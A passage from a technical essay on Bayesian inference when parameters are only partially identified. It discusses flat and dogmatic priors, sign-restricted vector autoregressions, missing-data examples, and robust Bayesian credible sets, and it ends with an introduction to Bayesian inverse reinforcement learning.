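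Moon and Schorfheide are more cautious about the ranking than Liao and Jiang. They recommend reporting the estimated identified set and the conditional prior with any credible set, but an analyst can do this and still use an informative prior. In the regression, a reader would see the whole parallelogram and learn that the posterior concentrates near (11, −7) because of the earlier study. A reader who distrusted that study could still use the parallelogram without the ranking.

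## Flat, improper and dogmatic priors

An analyst who needs a posterior but distrusts any ranking of the values in the identified set may look for a prior that doesn't rank them. The usual candidate is a flat prior, which gives every value the same density, but whether a prior is flat depends on how the analyst parameterizes the unknown quantity.

In the example of the two weights on a scale, suppose many weighings have shown that they weigh 2 kilograms together. One analyst gives x a flat density between 0 and 2. Another gives the ratio of the lighter weight to the heavier one a flat density between 0 and 1. Neither prior seems to favour a particular answer, but they imply different probabilities that the lighter weight is under half a kilogram. Under the first prior the probability is 1/2, because x must be below 0.5 or above 1.5. Under the second it is 1/3, because the ratio must be below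 1/3, its value when the weights are 0.5 and 1.5.

In general, if an analyst replaces θ with a one-to-one function of it, η, the density of η is the density of θ times |dθ/dη|. Unless that factor is constant, at most one of the two densities can be flat. In an identified model, the factor is a smooth part of the prior, and its influence fades as data accumulate. Along an unidentified direction, it belongs to the conditional prior, which the data do not update, so the two analysts would still be at 1/2 and 1/3 after a million more weighings.

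### Vector autoregressions and the choice of rotation

Macroeconomists have argued about this problem for over a decade. A vector autoregression predicts each of k variables, such as output, prices and interest rates, from recent values of all of them. Economists then attribute the forecast errors to k independent shocks with variance 1, such as a change in monetary policy. If L is the matrix of the variables' immediate responses to the shocks, the covariance matrix of the forecast errors is Σ = LLᵀ. The data identify Σ but not L, because LQ gives the same Σ for any orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), as QQᵀ is the identity matrix. So φ consists of Σ and the coefficients on past values, and Q is unidentified.

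Many researchers narrow the choice of Q with sign restrictions, for example that a tightening of monetary policy may not raise prices. *Uniform Priors for Impulse Responses* (Arias, Rubio-Ramírez and Waggoner, 2022) describes the conventional algorithm. It draws φ from its posterior, then draws Q from the uniform distribution over all orthogonal matrices, also called the Haar prior, and keeps the pair if the responses have the right signs.

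Baumeister and Hamilton (2015), in *Sign Restrictions, Structural Vector Autoregressions, and Useful Prior Information*, criticised this practice because a uniform prior on rotations is not uniform for the responses that economists care about. Each column of Q is a random point on the unit sphere in k dimensions, so a single entry x has a density proportional to

(1 − x²)^((k−3)/2)

Before any sign restrictions, a variable's immediate response to a shock equals the standard deviation of its forecast error times a number with this distribution. The square of that number is the share of the forecast-error variance that the shock explains.

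| Number of variables | Shape of the density | Probability that x is within 0.1 of zero | Probability that x is above 0.9 or below −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | U-shaped | 6% | 29% |
| 3 | flat | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | peaked at zero | 13% | 4% |
| 6 | more sharply peaked | 17% | 0.6% |

With two variables, the prior favours shocks that explain nearly all of a variable's forecast error or nearly none of it. With six, it almost rules out a shock that explains more than 81 per cent. So an economist who adds a variable to improve the forecasts also changes the prior for every shock, probably without meaning to.

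A model of a single market shows what this can do to a conclusion. Suppose the forecast errors of log price and log quantity have equal variances and correlation r, which is positive. Demand shocks move price and quantity in the same direction, and supply shocks move them in opposite directions. The analyst wants the supply elasticity, the percentage by which sellers increase the quantity when the price rises by 1 per cent. This is the quantity response to a demand shock divided by the price response. For the rotations that satisfy the sign restrictions, it equals

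r + √(1 − r²) × tan(a)

where the angle a lies between 0 and arccos(r). The identified set for the elasticity therefore runs from r to 1/r. The table gives the probability that the elasticity is below 1 under three priors, each of them flat in some sense.

| Correlation r | Identified set | Flat for the elasticity | Uniform for rotations | Flat for 1/elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 to 1.11 | 47% | 50% | 53% |
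| 0.5 | 0.5 to 2 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 to 10 | 9% | 50% | 91% |

An economist who writes the supply curve as quantity depending on price might choose the first prior, and one who writes it as price depending on quantity might choose the last. Unlimited data would reveal r but would not resolve their disagreement.

### Replies to the criticism

Inoue and Kilian (2020), in *The Role of the Prior in Estimating VAR Models with Sign Restrictions*, replied that the concerns were greatly overstated. Critics had examined the distribution of the responses with φ fixed at its maximum likelihood estimate. Inoue and Kilian objected that this distribution makes no sense as a Bayesian's prior, because the actual prior for the responses also includes the uncertainty about φ.

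Inoue and Kilian (2025), in *The Conventional Impulse Response Prior in VAR Models with Sign Restrictions*, show how to compute that prior by simulation. The researcher draws φ from its prior, combines each draw with many random rotations, and discards the combinations with the wrong signs. The remaining draws give a median and intervals for every response. Inoue and Kilian found no patently unreasonable priors in published models of monetary policy, petrol prices and the oil market. They also see no reason to want a flat prior. They note that, after a quarter-point rise in interest rates, most macroeconomists would consider a fall in GDP of 2 to 4 per cent less likely than one of 0 to 2 per cent.

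They are right that researchers should report the full prior and that a flat prior is not better just because it is flat. But the full prior describes beliefs before seeing the data, while the limiting posterior is the conditional prior at the true φ. The critics were looking at that conditional prior. A researcher might find the full prior for the supply elasticity reasonable and still be unwilling to give even odds, at every value of r, that the elasticity is below 1. It would be safer to report both the full prior and the conditional prior.

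Their argument about the width of the identified set is stronger. Inoue and Kilian (2026), in *When Is the Use of Gaussian-Inverse Wishart-Haar Priors Appropriate?*, point out that this width depends on the data as well as on the restrictions, so researchers can assess the influence of the Haar prior only case by case. In the market example, the same sign restrictions leave a narrow set when r is 0.9 and a very wide one when r is 0.1. In their 2025 paper, they urge caution only when the set is wide and the implied prior conflicts with the researcher's beliefs.

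Arias and colleagues defend the uniform prior on different grounds. Many questions in macroeconomics concern several responses at once, such as whether output falls while prices rise. They prove that the joint prior for the whole vector of responses is uniform over its identified set if and only if Q is uniform and independent of φ. In their example with two variables and no lags, the matrices L compatible with a given Σ form two circles in four-dimensional space, and a uniform prior on rotations spreads probability evenly along them. Each coordinate still has a U-shaped density, because a point moving steadily round a circle spends most of its time near the two ends of the coordinate's range. A different prior for Q can make the first variable's response to the first shock uniform, but that variable's response to the second shock then has zero density at zero. Baumeister and Hamilton had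 already shown that no prior makes both uniform.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't make the uniform prior neutral. Arias and colleagues conclude that under this prior only the sign restrictions distinguish between vectors of responses that fit the data equally well. That holds when one measures uniformity in terms of the responses. They also show that a uniform joint prior for other quantities, such as elasticities and the standard deviations of shocks, may require a non-uniform prior for Q. So even a researcher who wants a flat joint prior has to choose which quantities it should be flat over.

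Arias and colleagues also derive the prior for φ that makes the responses uniform before conditioning on φ. In a model with four variables, four lags and a constant, its density is proportional to the seventh power of the determinant of Σ, so doubling the determinant multiplies the density by 128. This prior is far from flat for Σ, but the data identify Σ and can correct it. On American data from 1984 to 2007, it gave wider bands for the responses than a standard alternative. They don't recommend it in every case, because it conflicts with the common belief that economic series are persistent.

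### How flat priors favour weak identification

A flat prior can distort even the posterior of an identified parameter. Kleibergen and Mavroeidis (2010), in *Identification robust priors for Bayesian Inference in DSGE models*, demonstrate this with an inflation equation like the one Koop and colleagues simulated. The data separate its coefficients on expected inflation and economic slack only if slack also depends on its value two periods earlier. The history of slack alone identifies a, the coefficient on that earlier value.

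In a simulation with a = −0.2, a flat prior on the coefficients of the linear forecasting equations gave a posterior centred on that value. A flat prior on the structural parameters produced a spurious peak at a = 0, where the two inflation coefficients are no longer separately identified.

A smaller model shows where the peak comes from. Suppose some observations measure a and others measure the product a × b, all with normal errors, and the analyst gives a and b flat priors. For a given a, the width of the range of b that fits the measured product is proportional to 1/|a|. When the analyst integrates over b, the posterior of a therefore gains a factor of 1/|a|. This factor is ten times as large at a = −0.02 as at a = −0.2, only because more values of b fit there. If b can be any number, the area under the peak at zero is infinite and the posterior is improper.

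Kleibergen and Mavroeidis recommend starting with a prior on the identified parameters and converting it into a prior on the structural ones, including the factor |dφ/dθ| that the change of variables requires. In the smaller model, a flat prior on a and on the product becomes a prior on a and b with density proportional to |a|, which cancels the 1/|a|. This is the Jeffreys prior, defined as the square root of the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how sharply the likelihood curves in each direction. In their simulation, the plotted posterior for the effect of slack spans about −750 to 1,000 under the flat prior and about −1 to 1.5 under the Jeffreys prior.

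However, this solution works only if the model identifies θ almost everywhere. In the sum example, the information matrix for x and y has four equal entries, so its determinant is zero for every x and y. The Jeffreys prior is then zero everywhere and cannot supply a conditional prior.

### Improper priors and samplers that wander

If x and y may be any numbers, a flat prior on the pair has infinite total probability, so it is improper. In an identified model, an improper prior often leads to a perfectly good posterior because the likelihood falls away on all sides. In the sum example it does not. After n observations with average z̄, the posterior density is proportional to

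exp(−n(z̄ − x − y)²/2)

which is the endless ridge described in Stan's user's guide, with an infinite area under it. Limiting x and y to a large range does not help for long. If the range runs from −K to K and the sum is close to 2, x is nearly uniform between −K and K, and the probability that x lies between −10 and 10 is about 10/K. As K grows, the probability of every fixed interval goes to zero, so there is no posterior for x to converge to.

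Software may still print one. The Gibbs sampler, a standard algorithm, alternates between drawing x given y and drawing y given x. Both steps look normal in every sense: given y, x has mean z̄ − y and variance 1/n, and given x, y has mean z̄ − x and variance 1/n. Combining the two steps gives

new x = old x + noise with variance 2/n

This is a random walk, which has no tendency to return to any value. After 10,000 rounds, the sampler's x is typically about 14 away from its starting point with 100 observations, but only 1.4 away with 10,000. A histogram of the draws would thus look narrower with more data, as if x had been estimated more precisely, but only because the sampler took smaller steps. The draws of x + y still have exactly the right distribution, with mean z̄ and variance 1/n, so a researcher who checks only the sum won't notice the problem. Starting the sampler from several widely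 separated values of x exposes it, because the runs don't converge.

A very wide proper prior makes the posterior of x proper but no more useful. If x and y have independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1,000, and their sum is known to be 2, then the posterior of x has mean 1 and standard deviation 707, which is the prior standard deviation divided by √2. With a prior standard deviation of 10,000, the posterior standard deviation would be 7,071.

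An improper prior is safe if the analyst confines it to φ, the data give φ a proper posterior, and the conditional prior is proper. The interval example, with its flat prior for φ, meets these conditions, as do many vector autoregressions. Researchers often use an improper prior for φ that Harald Uhlig popularised in 2005, but a uniform distribution over the rotations is proper because the set of rotations is bounded. However, the improper prior for φ makes the implied prior for the responses improper too, so researchers cannot simulate it to judge whether it is reasonable. Inoue and Kilian therefore use a proper prior for φ, and they report that the switch often changes the posterior little.

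### Exact assumptions and missing HIV tests

An identifying assumption, such as y = 3x in the sum example, removes the remaining uncertainty. In Bayesian terms, it is a conditional prior with all its probability on one point. Such a prior is dogmatic because it gives every alternative zero probability, which no data could raise. Baumeister and Hamilton (2020), in *Advances in Using Vector Autoregressions to Estimate Structural Magnitudes*, describe the traditional approach to identification as a claim to have exact prior information, and propose Bayesian inference as a way to admit that the information may be wrong.

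Gustafson's *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* compares inference with and without an exact assumption in a study of HIV prevalence. Of the 787 people who gave blood, 699 tested negative, 52 tested positive and 36 had missing results. The share of the sample with HIV would be 6.6 per cent if all the missing results were negative and 11.2 per cent if all were positive.

The usual assumption is that results are missing at random, meaning that whether a result is missing is unrelated to what it would have been. The 36 people with missing results then have the same prevalence as the others, 52/751 or 6.9 per cent. The alternative allows any relation and gives the fraction of positives among the missing results a uniform prior. Gustafson also allows for uncertainty about whether the results are missing at random by giving each of the two priors a weight of one half. Bayes'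 rule then revises the weights, and the overall posterior is the average of the two posteriors under the revised weights.

| Prior | Posterior mean | Standard deviation | Limit with unlimited data in the same proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing at random | 7.0% | 0.9 points | exactly 6.9% |
| Any relation | 9.1% | 1.7 points | flat from 6.6% to 11.2% |
| Average of the two | 7.5% | 1.4 points | 79% on 6.9%, the rest flat |

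The posterior under missing at random is about half as wide, and with more data it would shrink to a point. But suppose that people who suspect they have HIV are more likely to have missing results, so that 30 per cent of the missing results are positive. The true prevalence is then 8.0 per cent. In a study a hundred times as large, the posterior under missing at random would have a standard deviation of about 0.09 percentage points, and its mean would be 11 standard deviations below the true value. The wider posterior would include the true value at any sample size.

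The wider posterior relies on a uniform prior, which treats 7 per cent and 90 per cent as equally likely values for the share of missing results that are positive. Few epidemiologists would accept that when only 7 per cent of the recorded results are positive. A prior that makes large departures from missing at random improbable, without excluding them, would be more believable than either the uniform prior or the assumption that results are missing exactly at random. Gustafson mentions such priors but focuses on giving the exact assumption its own probability.

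To compare the choices more generally, he imagines many populations and asks how far the posterior mean would be from the true prevalence with unlimited data from each. The table shows the root mean squared error in percentage points. Its last row, for an investigator who always assumes that results are missing at random, follows from the same formulas. The errors are much larger than in the HIV study because half of the results are missing on average in these populations.

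| Investigator's prior | Results never missing at random | Missing at random in half the populations |
|---|---|---|
| Any relation | 15.8 | 16.2 |
| Average of the two | 17.7 | 13.6 |
| Always missing at random | 22.4 | 15.8 |

If the assumption holds in half the populations, an investigator who always makes it does slightly better than one who never does, but 41 per cent worse if it holds in none. Averaging gains 16 per cent in the first case and loses 12 per cent in the second. For another doubtful assumption, that a study recorded its outcomes correctly, Gustafson finds that averaging reduces the error by 25 per cent if half the populations satisfy the assumption and increases it by 45 per cent if none do. Each comparison requires a guess at how often the assumption is true, and the data in the HIV study seem to provide one.

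### When data can revise the probability of an assumption

The data raised the investigator's probability that the results were missing at random from 50 to 79 per cent, even though the 36 missing results were never observed. Gustafson calls this surprising for an assumption that statisticians consider untestable, and notes that such comparisons are often sensitive to the priors within each model.

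His general formula shows what happened. With unlimited data, the odds between two models change by the ratio of their prior densities for φ at its true value. In the HIV study, if p is the share of missing results, the ratio in favour of missing at random is

1 / (6p(1 − p))

which depends only on how many results are missing. The denominator, 6p(1 − p), is the density that a uniform prior over the four cells implies for p. It peaks at one half. Under missing at random, Gustafson gives p a uniform prior. When only 4.6 per cent of results are missing, the uniform prior fits better, and missing at random gets the credit. Had half the results been missing, its probability would have fallen to 40 per cent.

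Neither change is evidence about whether the missing results resemble the others. With a uniform prior on p in both models, the ratio would be exactly 1 for every data set, so the probability of missing at random would stay at one half and the averaged estimate would be about 8 per cent instead of 7.5. Giving φ the same prior in both models therefore seems wise, unless the assumption itself has implications for φ.

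Data can test some identifying assumptions but not others. Suppose researchers want the average effect of an exposure on the risk of a disease in a population with two groups, and they sample a fixed number of people from each group. Their data contain no information about the groups' shares of the population. If they assume that one group makes up exactly 15 per cent, they identify the average effect, but no amount of such data can change the probability of that assumption. They could instead assume that the exposure has the same effect in both groups, which makes the shares irrelevant. Enough data will show whether this assumption is true, because the data identify the effect within each group.

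Other assumptions lie in between. Suppose a study may have recorded some outcomes wrongly, sensitivity and specificity are both known to be at least 0.85, and the investigator starts with even odds that there were no errors. If almost nobody in one of the groups is recorded as positive, false positives must be very rare, which supports perfect recording. Recorded rates nearer the middle are consistent with recording either with or without errors. So the probability of perfect recording can rise to almost 100 per cent, but it can never fall below 42 per cent, even if the records contain many errors.

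In Gustafson's last example, a study may fail to record some people's exposure, and one of three models again assumes that the exposure has the same effect in both groups. That assumption is compatible with only a small part of the possible values of φ. When it is false, φ usually falls outside that part, and enough data refute it. But φ can fall inside by coincidence. The model then fits as well as the others, and it gains probability because its prior for φ was concentrated on the right region. The weight on the assumption started at one third and ended between 72 and 92 per cent whenever the data did not refute it, including in populations where it was false.

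## Reporting results without a single conditional prior

An analyst who uses a flat prior, or who averages over several identifying assumptions, still relies on a conditional prior that no data will correct. The alternative is to report conclusions that hold under every conditional prior. In the survey with refusers, for instance, the share of yes answers lies between 48 and 68 per cent whatever one assumes about the refusers.

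### Making the identified set the target

Unlimited data leave θ uncertain, but they determine the identified set exactly, because the set is a function of φ. *Bayesian inference in a class of partially identified models* (Kline and Tamer, 2016) therefore treats the set as the unknown quantity. The analyst puts a prior on φ only, draws many values of φ from its posterior, and computes the identified set for each draw, which gives a posterior distribution over sets.

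Suppose the survey approached 1,000 people, giving the lower end of the set a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. With a flat prior for φ, the probability that the whole set lies above 50 per cent, which would make a majority certain, is 7 per cent. The probability that at least part of the set lies above 50 per cent, which would make a majority possible, is almost 100 per cent. For a lower threshold of 45 per cent, the probability that the whole set lies above it is 98 per cent.

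These probabilities describe the identified set, not θ itself. In the interval example with 500 observations averaging 0 and λ = 1, the values 0.3 and 0.7 each belong to the identified set with a probability of nearly 100 per cent, although θ can't equal both. The method still involves a prior, because a prior for φ implies a prior over sets, as Kline and Tamer point out. But the data revise that prior. As the sample grows, the probability of a true statement about the set approaches one and that of a false statement approaches zero, except in borderline cases.

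### Why these sets regain frequentist coverage

A 90 per cent credible set for the identified set contains the whole set with 90 per cent posterior probability. In the interval example it runs from −0.074 to 1.074, which matches the confidence interval for the whole identified set. The two agree because the identified set depends only on φ, for which credible and confidence intervals coincide. A credible interval for θ also depends on the conditional prior for where θ lies within the set, and that prior has no counterpart in repeated sampling.

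Kline and Tamer prove that the agreement holds in large samples if the credible set's position relative to the estimate of φ is nearly independent of the error in that estimate. Roughly, this condition holds when the identified set is an interval whose ends change smoothly with φ. It can fail when an end has a kink. Suppose two data sources each supply a lower bound for θ, so that the higher bound applies, and the two true bounds are equal. If the estimates have independent normal errors of the same size and the priors are flat, a Bayesian can compute a limit that is below the higher bound with 95 per cent posterior probability. That limit is below the higher bound in only 80 per cent of repeated samples, because the higher of two noisy estimates tends to be too high.

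Kline and Tamer also guarantee coverage only for each fixed φ, not uniformly. In *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function*, Yuan Liao and Anna Simoni claim uniform validity over a class of models, even as the identified set shrinks to a point. Their claim holds in the interval example, where the multiplier for covering the whole set is the same for every λ.

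Their method describes a set by its support function, which gives the furthest that the set extends in each direction:

S(v) = the largest value of v · θ for θ in the identified set

where v is a direction of length one. For the interval from φ to φ + λ, the function is φ + λ in the upward direction and −φ in the downward direction. If a set is closed and convex (meaning that it contains every point between any two of its members), its support function describes it completely. Liao and Simoni prove that the posterior of this function is approximately normal in large samples, which leads to credible sets with the right frequentist coverage.

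Their credible sets come in pairs, an inner set and an outer set. In the interval example, the inner set runs from 0.074 to 0.926 and the outer set from −0.074 to 1.074. There is a 90 per cent probability that the identified set both contains the inner set and lies within the outer set. The inner set shows which values further data of the same kind are unlikely ever to exclude.

Liao and Simoni put a prior on the whole distribution of the data, so the analyst can start from moment inequalities without choosing a parametric likelihood. Florens and Simoni do something similar with a Dirichlet process, a standard prior over distributions, but do not aim for frequentist guarantees.

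### When φ is hard to write down or is a whole function

All these methods require the analyst to know how φ determines the identified set. *MCMC Confidence Sets for Identified Sets* (Chen, Christensen and Tamer, 2016) avoids this by putting a prior on θ and using only the likelihoods of the posterior draws. For a 90 per cent set, the analyst finds the likelihood that 90 per cent of the draws exceed, then keeps every θ whose likelihood is at least that high. In the sum example, this keeps all pairs whose sum is within about 1.645 standard errors of the sample average. The prior affects the draws of x however large the sample is, but their likelihoods depend only on the sum, so the prior's influence on the cutoff fades as the sample grows.

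The August 2026 paper by Tamer and Walker studies discrete choice models, where φ is a function that gives the probability of each choice for a person or firm with given characteristics. When a characteristic such as income is continuous, researchers have often grouped it into a few cells, which can lose information. Suppose the model requires some average to be at least zero at every income, and a candidate value of θ makes it 0.2 for the poorer half of a cell and −0.1 for the richer half. The average over the cell is 0.05, so the grouped data would not exclude this value, even though it violates the requirement for the richer half.

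Tamer and Walker instead put a prior on the whole function, using Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over smooth curves and surfaces. For each posterior draw of the choice probabilities, the analyst finds the values of θ that satisfy the model's inequalities at every observed combination of characteristics. Under conditions Tamer and Walker verify for this prior, the posterior concentrates on the true identified set. This is weaker than a guarantee of exact coverage, but it means the prior's effect on conclusions about the set disappears with enough data.

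When no value of θ satisfies all the inequalities, the identified set is empty and the model must be wrong. Tamer and Walker prove that the posterior probability of an empty set can detect this kind of misspecification in large samples. A wrong model may still have a non-empty identified set, so finding one does not show that the model is correct.

### Admitting every conditional prior

Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, keep θ as the target. They combine a single prior for φ with every conditional prior that assigns probability one to the identified set. Bayes' rule gives a class of posteriors, and they report its bounds. The results and figures used here come from the working-paper version, Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020).

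Consider the probability that θ lies in some range D. It is the average, over the posterior of φ, of the probability that the conditional prior gives to D. To make this as small as possible, choose a conditional prior that puts everything outside D whenever the identified set reaches outside it. Only when the set lies wholly within D is this impossible, and then D has probability one. Hence

lowest probability of D = posterior probability that the identified set lies within D

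highest probability of D = posterior probability that the identified set overlaps D

Kline and Tamer compute the same quantities but interpret them differently. In the survey of 1,000 people, the probability of a majority is at least 7 per cent and at most almost 100 per cent, whatever one assumes about the refusers. With 100,000 people, the lower limit falls to zero. The range widens because the additional data make it clear that the answer depends entirely on the refusers.

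The posterior means also form a range. If the identified set is an interval, the range runs from the posterior mean of its lower end to the posterior mean of its upper end. In the interval example with a flat prior for φ, it runs from the estimate of φ to that estimate plus λ, or from 0 to 1 with the data above. An analyst gets 0 with a conditional prior that always puts θ at the bottom of the set, and 1 with a prior that always puts it at the top.

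The range of posterior means converges to the true identified set if that set is convex. Otherwise, the range also includes the gaps in the set. For example, if observations have mean |a| and unlimited data show that |a| = 2, then a must be −2 or 2, but its posterior mean can be any value from −2 to 2. Convergence can also fail when the restrictions depend on the data. *Identification and Inference Under Narrative Restrictions* (2021) studies restrictions on shocks in particular historical episodes and concludes that the range of posterior means then no longer consistently estimates the identified set, although it still covers every choice of prior.

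A 90 per cent robust credible region has at least 90 per cent probability under every posterior in the class. Giacomini and Kitagawa choose the shortest such interval, which is again −0.074 to 1.074 in the interval example. They prove that in large samples it covers the whole identified set at the stated rate. The proof requires smoothness conditions like those above, and the result again holds only for each fixed φ.

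They then measure the contribution of a particular conditional prior as

1 − (width of the ordinary credible interval / width of the robust credible region)

With a uniform conditional prior, the ordinary interval in the example runs from 0.047 to 0.953, so the measure is 21 per cent. In the survey with unlimited data, the measure is 10 per cent for the analyst with the uniform prior and 77 per cent for the one who expects refusers to mean no. The measure shows how much a prior narrows the interval, but a low figure does not mean the prior is harmless. If an analyst were certain that the refusers would either all say yes or all say no, with equal probability, the measure would be zero even though the prior excludes every share in between.

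### What happens to output when interest rates rise

Giacomini and Kitagawa apply their method to a vector autoregression of the American federal funds rate, output, inflation and the real money stock, using quarterly data from 1965 to early 2006. They ask how output responds to an unexpected tightening of monetary policy. All the versions below assume that, for two quarters, the tightening does not raise inflation or money and does not lower the interest rate. Some also assume that it has no immediate effect on output, no long-run effect on output, or both. The ordinary credible intervals use the uniform prior on rotations.

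The table gives the response of output after ten quarters, in per cent.

| Assumptions besides the signs | Ordinary 90% interval | Range of posterior means | Robust 90% region | Lowest probability of a negative response | Contribution of the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.43 to 0.14 | −0.42 to 0.25 | −0.62 to 0.47 | 1.3% | 48% |
| no immediate effect | −0.43 to 0.14 | −0.38 to 0.17 | −0.57 to 0.39 | 6.5% | 40% |
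| no long-run effect | −0.43 to 0.01 | −0.32 to 0.03 | −0.53 to 0.24 | 44.8% | 43% |
| neither effect | −0.40 to −0.01 | −0.29 to −0.08 | −0.50 to 0.13 | 74.9% | 38% |

In the last row, an economist going by the ordinary interval alone would conclude with 90 per cent credibility that tightening lowers output. The robust region includes zero, so that conclusion depends partly on the prior for rotations. Still, the probability of a negative response is at least 75 per cent under every conditional prior. In Kline and Tamer's terms, there is a 75 per cent posterior probability that every response compatible with φ is negative. With the sign restrictions alone, that probability is 1.3 per cent, although the ordinary interval looks only moderately different.

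The method also shows which assumptions matter. Suppose the economist assumes that the central bank does not react to output within the same quarter. Adding the assumption of no immediate effect on output gives posterior means between −0.09 and −0.06 after one quarter. Adding the assumption of no long-run effect instead gives means between 0.02 and 0.25. The estimated sign depends on the second assumption, whatever the conditional prior.

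### Reporting one prior alongside the set

Moon and Schorfheide recommend keeping a single prior but reporting the estimated identified set and the conditional prior along with the credible set. In the survey, a reader with a different opinion about the refusers could then replace the analyst's conditional prior and recompute the interval.

This is the only one of the three approaches that lets the analyst use real knowledge about the refusers, perhaps from an earlier follow-up study. Giacomini and Kitagawa also see a place for it. They offer their output as an alternative or an addition to a standard Bayesian analysis, and say that even a researcher with a credible prior needs to communicate with people who have different priors. The conditional prior is hard to describe in a large model. One sentence can describe it for the survey, but the prior for a response in a vector autoregression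 changes with φ. Researchers could publish their posterior draws of φ with the range of responses that each draw allows, so that readers could at least apply their own prior to a single response.

### Are the sets too wide, and the priors too strange?

Robust regions are often too wide to support a recommendation. Giacomini and Kitagawa do not count this as a disadvantage of their method, because researchers can treat a wide set as a reason to look for further credible restrictions, and policymakers can see from it how much ambiguity they face. This is a good answer when the analyst has nothing more to go on, but not when the analyst leaves relevant evidence out of the report.

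The sets can be narrow. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) studies the oil market under tight restrictions. For responses to an oil supply shock, its robust 68 per cent intervals are similar to the ordinary ones. Where the conditional prior has more influence, the robust intervals still tend to exclude zero in the same cases as the ordinary ones.

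A Bayesian may also object that most priors in the class don't describe anyone's beliefs. The lowest probability of a majority comes from someone who is certain that no refuser would say yes, or at least that too few would to make a majority. In the monetary example, the limiting prior picks the most extreme rotation for each φ, and that rotation may differ from quarter to quarter. So if a graph shows the limits for twenty quarters, a single prior may not reach all of them.

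The reply is that the limits describe what the data and shared assumptions can establish, and no one has to believe the priors that reach them. Analysts who find the full class too permissive can restrict it. *Estimation Under Ambiguity* calls the single prior and the full class extremes and proposes a set of priors between them. A simple version for the survey gives 80 per cent weight to the uniform prior and 20 per cent to any other prior. With unlimited data, the probability of a majority is then between 72 and 92 per cent, compared with exactly 90 under the uniform prior alone and anywhere from 0 to 100 under the full class. The data can't show whether 20 per cent is enough weight for other priors, but readers can see how the range changes with that weight.

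### Choosing an action

Choosing an action based on a range of probabilities requires a decision rule. A common one is minimax, which chooses the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss. *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read, 2021) reviews robust methods for checking sensitivity and for making decisions under ambiguity.

*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) applies this rule to all conditional priors at once. As with the lowest probability, the conditional prior can put θ at the worst point of the identified set separately for each φ, so the worst-case posterior expected loss equals the posterior mean of the worst-case loss. An analyst can therefore draw φ from its posterior, find the largest loss within each identified set, and average these losses. The paper also gives a version for regret, the difference between the loss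 from an action and the loss from the best action for the true θ.

These rules can lead to different decisions. In the example of the imperfect test, the prevalence is between 6 and 29 per cent. Suppose a health authority can eliminate the disease with a programme that costs as much as the harm from a prevalence of 20 per cent. The loss is 20 with the programme and up to 29 without it, so the programme is the minimax-loss choice. But if the prevalence is 6 per cent, the loss with the programme is 14 more than necessary, whereas the loss from doing nothing is at most 9 more than necessary, which happens if the prevalence is 29 per cent. Doing nothing is therefore the minimax-regret choice.

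Critics can fairly say that choosing a rule has replaced choosing a prior. The authority that minimises its worst loss acts as if it were certain that the prevalence is 29 per cent, and the one that minimises its worst regret acts as if the expected prevalence were the midpoint, 17.5 per cent. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* counts it as an advantage that the robust rule does not depend on a conditional prior that data cannot revise. That is true, but a policymaker still has to defend the rule, and further testing cannot show which rule was right.

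Information about the test itself can make the choice unnecessary. If a validation study showed that at most 1 per cent of people without the disease test positive, the prevalence would have to be between 19 and 29 per cent. The programme could then waste at most 1, and both rules would favour it.

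## What demonstrations reveal about a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Stuart Russell posed in 1998, is the problem of working out what an agent wants by watching what it does. Researchers have since used it to study animal behaviour and to train machines on tasks such as driving, which people can demonstrate more easily than describe. The unknown is the agent's reward function, which assigns a number to each thing the agent might do. Different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour, so demonstrations only partially identify the reward. Part of any posterior for the reward is therefore a conditional prior that more demonstrations never revise.

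### Rewards, values and policies

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward function, a discount factor, and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities give the chance of moving to each next state, and they depend only on the current state and action.

Suppose a mouse lives in a cage with two rooms, A and B, and every minute it either stays or switches rooms. The rooms are the states, and staying and switching are the actions. The reward R(s, a) is what the mouse gets immediately from taking action a in state s. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces later rewards. If γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 when it comes one step later and 0.81 two steps later.

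A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The value V(s) is the expected discounted total of everything the agent will receive from state s onwards. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

where s′ is the next state. A perfectly optimal agent always takes an action with the highest Q.

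### The Bayesian form

Ramachandran and Amir gave the problem a Bayesian form in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). They argued that a single best-fitting reward function can't represent what the analyst knows. In their example, an expert keeps returning to three states, and a high reward in any one of them would explain this. So they put a prior on reward functions and updated it with the expert's actions.

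The update needs a likelihood, and for this they assume what is now called a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, who picks actions with probability proportional to the exponential of β times their value:

π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b))

where the sum runs over all actions b. If β = 1 and one action is worth 1 more than another, the demonstrator picks it 2.7 times as often. A very large β gives an almost perfect agent, and a β near zero gives one that picks at random. Ramachandran and Amir compute Q as if the expert will act optimally at every later step.

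"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" suggests several priors for different problems: a uniform prior between −Rmax and Rmax, an improper flat prior, a normal or Laplace prior if most states have negligible rewards, and a beta prior with peaks at both ends of the range if a few states are goals. The value of any fixed policy is linear in the rewards, so the best policy under the posterior is the one that is optimal for the posterior mean reward.

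The probability of the demonstrations is the product of π(a | s) over the observed choices, so the reward affects it only through the policy. If the analyst also learns from the transitions, they contribute further factors, but those don't involve the reward. In the terms used so far, the reward function is θ, the policy is φ, and the identified set is the reward equivalence class, the set of reward functions that give the demonstrations the same probability. Unlimited demonstrations determine φ if the demonstrator keeps returning to every state, because the share of visits on which it takes each action then converges to the policy.

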